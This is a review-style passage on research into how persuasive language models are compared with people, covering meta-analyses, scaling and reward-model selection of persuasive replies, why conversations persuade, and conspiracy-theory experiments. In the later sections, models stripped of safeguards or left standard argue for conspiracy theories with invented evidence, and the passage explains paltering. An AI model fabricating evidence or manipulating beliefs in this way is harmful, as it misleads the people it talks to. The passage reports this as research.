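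Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $100 with advertisements and $48 to $74 with chatbots, but they reduced only the advertisements' effect to account for conditions outside a survey. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive in those conditions and used the lowest answer, 1%. Showing an advertisement to one person costs about 5 cents. If its lasting effect of 5 percentage points is cut to 1% of its size, gaining one extra supporter takes 2,000 showings, or $100. Using the median expert's answer, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7.

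Newer models changed the result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, published in March 2026 by members of the same group, covers two more experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models raised the share of people who supported the lower college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and each raised it by more than a campaign video did (13.5 points).

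The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker, because a technical fault made a blank page appear in place of the human video. The researchers used an estimate from their earlier study, which was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The models' average of 13.6 is higher than either figure, but this comparison is across separate experiments.

The models also differed from one another. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of people on its side.

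| Experiment | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, August 2025 | 22.4 (Sonnet 4) | 20.9 (2.5 Flash) | 19.0 (GPT-4.1) | 18.8 (Grok 4) |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 | 15.9 (Sonnet 4) | 14.1 (2.5 Flash) | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 12.7 (Grok 4) |
| Both issues, November 2025 | 18.7 (Sonnet 4.5) | 14.7 (Gemini 3) | 15.6 (GPT-5) | 11.8 (Grok 4) |

The November experiment had no human comparison, and its models always argued against the participant's existing view, so its figures are not directly comparable with August's. Still, the gap between its best and worst models, 6.9 points, was as large as the models' average lead over the immigration video. Instructions also affected persuasiveness. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the same instruction changed the other three models' effects by less than 2 points. GPT-5's effect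 fell similarly in November. Without that instruction, it was the most persuasive model in the experiment.

Better models may explain why chatbots went from being about as persuasive as people to being more persuasive between 2024 and 2025, but the experiments can't separate that effect from those of other changes. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in August 2025, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment with Claude 3.7. The earlier instructions told Claude to listen, build rapport and use simple language, while the later ones either gave no advice or asked for information.

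### Problems with the average

Hölbling and colleagues ended the literature search for their meta-analysis on 22 May 2025, and the newest model it covers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They screened 112 papers and kept only seven. They excluded four of the others because they could not obtain the necessary statistics. All seven included papers recruited participants through online panels, mostly in the United States.

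The pooled result is fairly stable within those limits. It stayed close to zero when the researchers left out any single study or used only peer-reviewed work (*g* = 0.05, interval −0.05 to 0.15). An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and gave a *g* of 0.01.

A bigger difficulty is that the average combines different kinds of comparison. Hölbling and colleagues say their strict criteria isolate the persuasive power of the models themselves, but the Yale comparisons don't do this because they set a conversation against a video. The vaccination study measured how effective readers thought a message was, and Chen and colleagues point out that such judgments rarely match real changes in attitude. Only 1,308 of the 17,422 participants, fewer than 8%, took part in experiments where people and models both chatted live. Those experiments,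 the GPT-4 debates and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet quiz from the previous section, supply three of the 12 comparisons. The model was more persuasive in all three, and clearly so in two.

The researchers also tried to explain why the results varied. The model, the format and the subject each explained very little on its own. One-shot messages, for instance, scored only 0.05 lower than conversations (interval −0.20 to 0.10). When the researchers analyzed all three factors together, they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and the gap between one-shot messages and conversations grew to 0.49.

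The joint model may be weaker evidence than it looks that the setting decides the outcome. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, which means that it may describe accidents in the data. There is good reason to think so, because the model has six adjustable numbers: a starting value, one for format, two for subject and two for the family of language model. The seven studies each have a different combination of these features, and six adjustable numbers can closely match almost any seven such results, whatever caused them.

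The effect of format is also hard to separate from the effect of the language model used. Every GPT-3 comparison used one-shot messages, and every Claude comparison used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, in one small study of health stories and another of debates. The estimated advantage of conversation therefore depends heavily on two studies that also differ in subject.

The joint model even gets a known result wrong. For a conversation with Claude on a subject other than health or politics, its numbers add up to

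0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065,

which puts people slightly ahead. The only study of that kind is the quiz, in which Claude led by 7.6 percentage points.

A later meta-analysis shows how much the result depends on which studies are included. In July 2026, *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to study nearly the same question. Two of the original researchers took part in the project. The agents' analysis took half an hour and cost about $1.50. It covered 20 effects from eight studies, five of which were in the original meta-analysis. The pooled *g* was 0.14 (interval 0.06 to 0.23), a small but clear lead for the models.

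Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysing published data. But that tolerance is larger than either estimate, and a reader would draw different conclusions from 0.02 and 0.14. The higher figure isn't more reliable, because the agents included one study that measured which messages people preferred. None of the agents' effects came from Claude 3.7, so they must have left out at least the second Yale experiment. Their question also allowed comparisons with messages that weren't human attempts to persuade.

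### What newer models change, and what remains in dispute

Those who think models are more persuasive can reply that the meta-analysis's average is out of date. In 2026, after its literature search had ended, Hackenburg and colleagues tested stronger models in live conversation and found them more persuasive than debaters and canvassers. The reply is convincing for live conversation. The few live contests in the meta-analysis already tended to favour the models, so its pooled *g* of 0.02 gives little reason to doubt the later result.

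Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing different models with different kinds of human work. In 2022, GPT-3's short messages were about as persuasive as those of lay writers, and no later contest contradicts that. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did about as well as campaign videos, and nearly a year later, newer models did better than one such video.

None of these experiments compares a single message from a 2026 model with one by a professional writer, so the consultants' near-draw with GPT-4 in 2023 is still the closest test. Persuasiveness may also depend on the subject. In the vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a GPT-4o chatbot did no better than official leaflets, even though it could answer parents' questions. In the automated rerun, models were more persuasive than people in politics (*g* = 0.18) but not in health (−0.02), although the health results came from only a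 few studies.

It is also unclear whether models argue better than people or just say more. GPT-4 and the consultants wrote about 187 words each, and they were about equally persuasive on the liberal positions. In the 2026 contest, coached debaters matched a model once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Both results are consistent with a model and a skilled person being about equally persuasive at the same length.

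## Why conversations with models persuade

Researchers have four main explanations for why people change their minds after talking with a language model. The model may supply more information than a person could, tailor its arguments to the individual, or write with more conviction, or people may resist it less. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

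If information is what persuades people, conversations with more facts should be more persuasive, whether a person or a model is writing. A model that has to write as slowly as a person should then lose much of its advantage over people.

If tailoring matters most, a model should be more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*.

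If conviction explains models' lead, models should sound more certain than people, and persuaders who sound certain should do better. If people resist models less, the same words should be more persuasive when the reader believes an AI wrote them.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest test of these ideas is a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

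The researchers randomly varied which model a participant talked to, what instructions the model had, whether it received facts about the participant, and whether it had extra training in persuasion. This let them estimate how much each contributed.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

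Smaller experiments have produced different results. Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with that of Argyle et al. (2025), and Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that neither customised messages nor long conversations with bots worked better than a single basic argument. Even the larger study's comparison doesn't show that the give-and-take itself helps, because seven turns usually contain far more than 200 words, so people who had a conversation also read more arguments.

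### Model size and training

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They gave one set of models identical training in conversation, so these models differed mainly in size. Within this set, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points of persuasion (interval 1.42 to 2.25).

The smallest model in the set, a version of Qwen, moved opinions by 1.2 points. The largest, a version of Llama, used about 5,000 times as much compute and moved them by 8.7. Since 5,000 is roughly 10 to the power of 3.7, the rule predicts a gap of

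3.7 × 1.83 = 6.8 points,

which is close to the actual gap of 7.5.

Among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for conversation themselves, size poorly predicted persuasiveness. A tenfold increase in compute added only 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both are several times larger by outside estimates.

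The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 8.6 points. The researchers believe the two are the same size and differ only in post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned to predict text. They would expect a hundredfold increase in compute to add 3.2 points, which is about the size of the gap between the two versions. But OpenAI did this post-training privately, so the researchers can't tell from this comparison which change made the newer version more persuasive.

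The researchers tested two of their own methods for training models to persuade. They first trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the study. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

Their other method, reward modelling, worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would turn out to be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one.

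Suppose a persuadee objects that a new railway would cost too much. The candidate replies are a story about a commuter, a list of the savings from similar lines, and a question about what the persuadee would fund instead. If the reward model predicts final shifts of 6, 9 and 7 points respectively, the persuadee sees only the list of savings. This selection does not train the persuading model.

Reward modelling raised the effect of a small Llama model from 5.93 to 8.97 points. This appears to be the source of the study's headline claim that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%:

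(8.97 − 5.93) ÷ 5.93 = 0.51.

The gain is large relative to a weak starting point, but it amounts to three points on the 100-point scale. It made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, though a version of GPT-4o chose every reply. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points, on top of an average effect of 9.8 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between.

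### Instructions and personal facts

Each model also received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the other person's moral values, point out that other people agreed, or give plenty of facts and evidence. Another described deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out and listens to someone's views before offering arguments.

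The instruction to give information worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the simplest instruction. This is the 27% gain from prompting that the study reports. The next-best instruction added 1.4 points. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. The researchers caution that such methods may work better when people use them than when models do, for instance if the person being persuaded doubts that a machine can empathise with them.

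The advantage of information is not universal, since a similar instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the Yale group's August 2025 experiment.

The researchers tested three ways of personalising arguments, which means tailoring them to facts about the person being persuaded. In the first experiment, they gave the model the participant's opening rating and written reasons for it. Later, they trained the models and the reward model using this information and nine more facts, such as age, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

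| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute than the leading models (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Reward modelling, small Llama model | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Reward modelling, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to give information | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

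The personalisation result is much more precise than the one from Salvi and colleagues' debates, which left unclear whether personal facts helped GPT-4. It also agrees with another large study, published in *Nature*. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the models in both studies persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, rather than by tailoring arguments to their personality.

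However, the small gain from personalisation is mainly evidence about the effect of giving a model facts about a person beforehand. Even without a personal profile, every model could read what the person wrote and respond to it. If someone said she was worried about the cost of a policy, the model could address that worry. The small gain therefore doesn't show that responding to the individual is unimportant.

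Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive options. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across the study, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They also contained far more information, with 22.5 claims per conversation that could be checked against evidence, whether true or false, compared with the usual 5.6.

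### More claims, more persuasion

The researchers used GPT-4o to count such claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to give information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

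The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves. That leaves a lot unexplained, especially for the Llama models. Reward modelling added 1.15 claims to their conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that would raise persuasion by only about 0.35 points, but it rose by 2.32. Perhaps an extra claim matters more in a conversation that has few of them. Or the reward model may also have selected for something else, such as how well a reply answered the persuadee's objection.

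Practical information may be especially persuasive. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a comparison in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader. One of the researchers attributes much of GPT-4's success to practical help, such as naming specific vegan brands or universities. The human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, which should be an advantage if tailoring arguments to people makes them more persuasive.

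### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of information more directly in the 2026 contest between models and people. In Study 2, they tried to close the gap between the two by coaching the human debaters and by making models write as slowly and briefly as people.

Forty-three of the 56 elite debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the person they were trying to persuade, and what the AI would have written at any point in the conversation.

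After coaching, the debaters wrote about ten more words per message and made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. This implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, while the models made about 37. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the increase could be due to chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the models.

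The researchers then limited the models' throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. They wanted the models to match the debaters' averages of about 51 words per message and a wait of about 92 seconds before each message appeared. The delay was easy to impose, but when told to write 51 words, some models regularly wrote more and others wrote less.

So each day, the researchers gave each model a new target that would correct its average so far:

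next target = (desired average − share completed × average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed).

Suppose that a model is halfway through its conversations and has averaged 60 words per message. The next target is

(51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 21 ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

If it then averages 42 words over the second half, its overall average will be 51. In practice, the models averaged 55 words and had a delay of 92 seconds.

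At this pace, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones (interval 2.8 to 5.5), although conversations with both lasted about the same number of turns. The restricted models still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. Speed and length therefore seem to explain the models' lead over the debaters, but not most of their persuasive effect.

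Persuadees' ratings of their partners fit the information explanation. Restricting the models lowered persuadees' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only slightly more than half as much.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The restricted models also seemed 7.5 points more human to the people they talked to. If people resist a human persuader more than a machine, some of the lost persuasiveness could have come from seeming more human rather than from the missing information.

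### What the claim count can and cannot explain

The researchers compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, covering both people and models. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A line fitted through the 13 points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (*R*² = 0.89). The relationship was about as strong among the human conditions alone and among the models alone.

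Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, little difference remained between people and models. The gap was 0.9 points when they excluded the restricted models and 1.4 points in the opposite direction when they included them, and both differences could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that persuasive conversations contain many claims, but it doesn't establish that each claim causes some of the persuasion. The researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to make 5, 15 or 30 claims. The conditions with more claims also had longer messages and different writers, and either difference could have increased persuasion. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers analyzed both together, so length alone is a less likely explanation. But a persuader who is good at finding relevant facts may also be good at organizing an argument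 or answering objections.

The 2025 study comes closer to a causal test because it randomly assigned the instructions. But telling a model to give more facts may change its tone and structure as well as the number of claims it makes.

If the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, or that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

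Study 2 also suggests that making more claims doesn't always make a conversation more persuasive. The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but were no more persuasive. The models' conversations contained only about a quarter more words, so most of the difference came from making more claims per word. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the rest of what they wrote also helped persuade people.

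### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues looked for another explanation in the wording of their quiz conversations, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been more persuasive than people who had a cash incentive. They counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the highest degree of something. Claude used more of them than people did, and quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used them.

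The researchers estimated how much of Claude's lead each of five features of the text could account for. In this analysis Claude led by 7.9 percentage points, and maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points (interval 0.7 to 2.7). The estimate for word count was much larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the researchers couldn't tell whether length mattered. Claude also used fewer cautious expressions such as "maybe", but this made no clear difference to compliance.

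Even the result for maximizers is tentative. The researchers counted words without considering how the persuaders used them, and maximizers may simply be common in text that persuades for other reasons. DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

In the 2026 contest, the models used fewer maximizers, fewer "boosters" (milder intensifiers such as "deeply") and fewer cautious expressions than the human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all three, the models' lead did not shrink. These results contradict the idea that models win by sounding more certain.

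The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A quiz question has a right answer, and a partner who sounds sure may seem more likely to know it. Sounding sure may matter less on a policy question, where the answer usually depends on reasons and values. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and neither randomly varied how confident the wording was.

Differences in style don't always affect persuasion. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) analyzed arguments from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models used more complex sentences and more moral language than people did, but were about equally persuasive.

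### Arguing back less

The remaining explanation concerns the person being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It had been instructed to always argue against the participant's starting position.

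Participants argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI, so they defend their own view less.

The design suits the question because only the label differed at the start. But a preference for morning exercise is easy to give up, whereas people may defend their views on immigration or abortion whoever they are talking to, because they care about the issue even if they can't win the argument.

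Evidence from other topics is mixed. PsyPost reports that in Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more. But the participants were guessing, and a strong argument may have made them suspect an AI. In the Yale group's experiment on college fees for immigrants, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

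People might also argue back less because they don't have time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages arriving almost instantly may leave people less opportunity to evaluate each claim. This could happen even if people believed that the writer was human, and it would give another reason why the restricted models were less persuasive. However, opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and in the researchers' follow-up, the models' effects did not fade faster than those of human persuaders.

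The evidence is strongest for information, because two large sets of experiments support it and the models lost their lead in Study 2 when the length of their writing was limited. Tailoring messages to a personal profile adds little. A well-designed experiment supports reduced resistance, but the effect probably depends on the topic. Confident wording explains at most a small part of the models' lead.

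### Does speed count as using knowledge better?

If models beat human debaters by writing more and faster, it is unclear whether they use their knowledge better or only present more of it.

One answer is that using knowledge in a conversation includes recalling it in time to say it, so the models' speed is part of their skill. By the time of Study 2, the debaters had received about 16 hours of paid preparation and had chosen the issues themselves, but they still made only four or five checkable claims in a typical conversation. The models found dozens of relevant claims and fitted them into replies to a particular person almost at once. Burnell and colleagues propose judging a system by what it accomplishes, and by that standard the models used knowledge better.

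The other answer is that using knowledge well means choosing the right facts, and a fast writer can succeed without doing so. A lawyer who cites forty precedents may win because one of them happens to convince the judge. In Study 2, when models had to be as brief as people, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though they made more claims. This suggests they were no better at deciding what to say. Some of the debaters' delay also came from typing, which has little to do with how well they understood the issue.

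Both answers are reasonable, but to different questions. Someone choosing between a model and a debater to argue by text should care about the whole result, including speed. Someone who wants to know whether models are better at choosing arguments should look at the restricted comparison, which shows a tie. The tie is still impressive, because the models matched elite debaters with coaching. The restricted models' effect of nearly 10 points was also about twice that of the random lay people in Study 1, although the two effects come from separate experiments.

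Letting debaters dictate their replies would show how much of the unrestricted models' lead comes from typing speed.

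## Whether persuasion by models depends on truth

A count of checkable claims includes both true and false ones, so it doesn't show whether models need accurate claims to persuade people or only claims that sound accurate.

If models persuade because they can draw on more facts, they should do better when they argue for the truth. A true statement usually has more evidence behind it than a false one, and a model trained on a lot of text can find that evidence. If making many claims is enough to persuade people, a model could invent facts and do just as well. It might even do better, because it could choose the most convincing story, whether or not it was true.

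In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lies swayed people at least as much as its honest advice did, which points towards the second prediction. But few quiz takers probably had firm views about the name of Darwin's ship. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many people believe them firmly and there is plenty of evidence against most of them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

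The hopeful view comes mainly from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy theories satisfy a need, such as the need for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore does little to weaken them. The researchers suspected that believers had never heard good enough evidence against their theories. A committed believer often knows a long list of supposed facts, and few sceptics can answer all of them.

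In two experiments in early 2024, American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50. They randomly assigned about 60% of them to a three-round conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to refute the theory by addressing the reasons the participant had given. The control group talked with GPT-4 Turbo about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

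In both experiments, people who discussed their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment (interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In the first, 27% of them ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved by 5.8 points, although the interval only just excludes zero. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that belief had recovered.

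These figures come from the original paper, which later needed correcting. In 2026 the journal *Science* warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has contained a corrected version since September 2026. The number of believers in the main analysis dropped from 2,190 to 2,044, but the researchers still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his students reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, though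 the numbers may change slightly.

GPT-4 Turbo's claims also seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a CIA programme of mind-control experiments, and the conversations did not reduce their belief. We would expect this result if persuasion depends on truth, but it comes from only about two dozen people, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

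### Removing the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones mattered. The standard conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. It worked about as well when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented it as a debate. But when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%).

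The conversations lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more. But even among people whose trust in AI was well below average, the researchers estimated a drop of 10.7 points after pooling three experiments.

One condition tested the amount of information. The researchers asked GPT-4 to be as brief as possible, which halved the length of its replies and cut its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. At the rate of 0.30 points per claim from the 2025 study of 19 models, the shorter conversations should have lost

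(26.2 − 17.7) × 0.30 = 2.6 points.

Instead, they did better by an estimated 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The political study's figure therefore doesn't seem to apply to conspiracy theories. Perhaps further claims add little once a few have addressed the believer's own evidence.

This experiment is strong evidence that GPT-4 persuaded people mostly through facts and reasoning, but it can't show whether the facts have to be true, because GPT-4 was nearly always arguing for the correct conclusion. In 2024 the researchers had already identified the balance between persuading people of true and of false content as a key open question.

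### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model's persuasiveness depends on truth in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because convinced believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. The experiments had no control group because earlier ones had found almost no change after unrelated chats. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

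The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The first used a version that the researchers had trained to ignore nearly all its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version, but the researchers told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The table counts a claim as false if the automated check scored it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

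| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory and when arguing against it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, as the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to. One participant gave a 49% rating to the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and a 99% rating after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it.

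People also liked the misleading version more. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger and felt it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the one promoting the theory. One reason may be that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so a model arguing against the theory was also contradicting them.

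In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when GPT-4o argued for the truth, a difference that the averages do not show. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. However, the scale may explain part of the gap. Average belief began at 55, so someone starting there could fall by 40 points to 15 but would have to reach 95 to rise by as much. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

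Corrections worked well. After the experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. But these corrections came immediately and openly from the researchers who had arranged the deception, and someone misled outside an experiment may never get a correction.

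### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, telling the model to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but it remained about as good at refuting them. This is the clearest evidence that truth can have an advantage in persuasion.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o did not try. It often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. A rough calculation gives the average rise in the other 85.2%:

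(4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 = 7.9 points.

The standard model had moved people 11.9 points. So of the 7.3-point drop, about 4 points came from weaker arguments and about 3 from conversations in which the model changed sides or declined. Costello and colleagues also compared the two directions using only conversations in which GPT-4o would have argued either side. Refuting a theory moved people 3.1 points further than promoting it, although the interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1. The truth therefore seems to have a small advantage when both sides are limited to accurate claims.

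The advantage is small partly because accurate statements can mislead. For example, a persuader could truthfully say that American officials once proposed staging attacks to justify a war with Cuba, and leave the listener to conclude that they also staged the attacks of 11 September 2001. Researchers call this paltering, and checking each claim separately would not catch it. Even with the standard model, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points, about as much as the rest.

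The fourth experiment tested four newer models with 1,272 participants. The researchers allowed all four models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
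| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so people ended up believing the theory less. So a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, although the other three companies had not. Among the models that complied, those that lied more were not more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was half of Grok's, and Claude was at least as persuasive.

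### What people would share

Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about the theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. The models had a much larger effect on posting when they argued for the truth. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by fewer than 9 points, and that rise could be due to chance. Gemini's effect was even smaller.

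Private belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions, so belief alone can't explain the difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything in the study, and people may be less careful online than they say they would be.

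### Accuracy when nobody asks for lies

The conspiracy experiments mostly allowed models to lie. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how accurate models are when told mainly to persuade. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations about British politics, and a version of it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The two professional fact-checkers who had tested the claim counts gave accuracy scores that correlated closely with the automated ones (0.84). But they checked only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the automated scores may be less reliable for other models.

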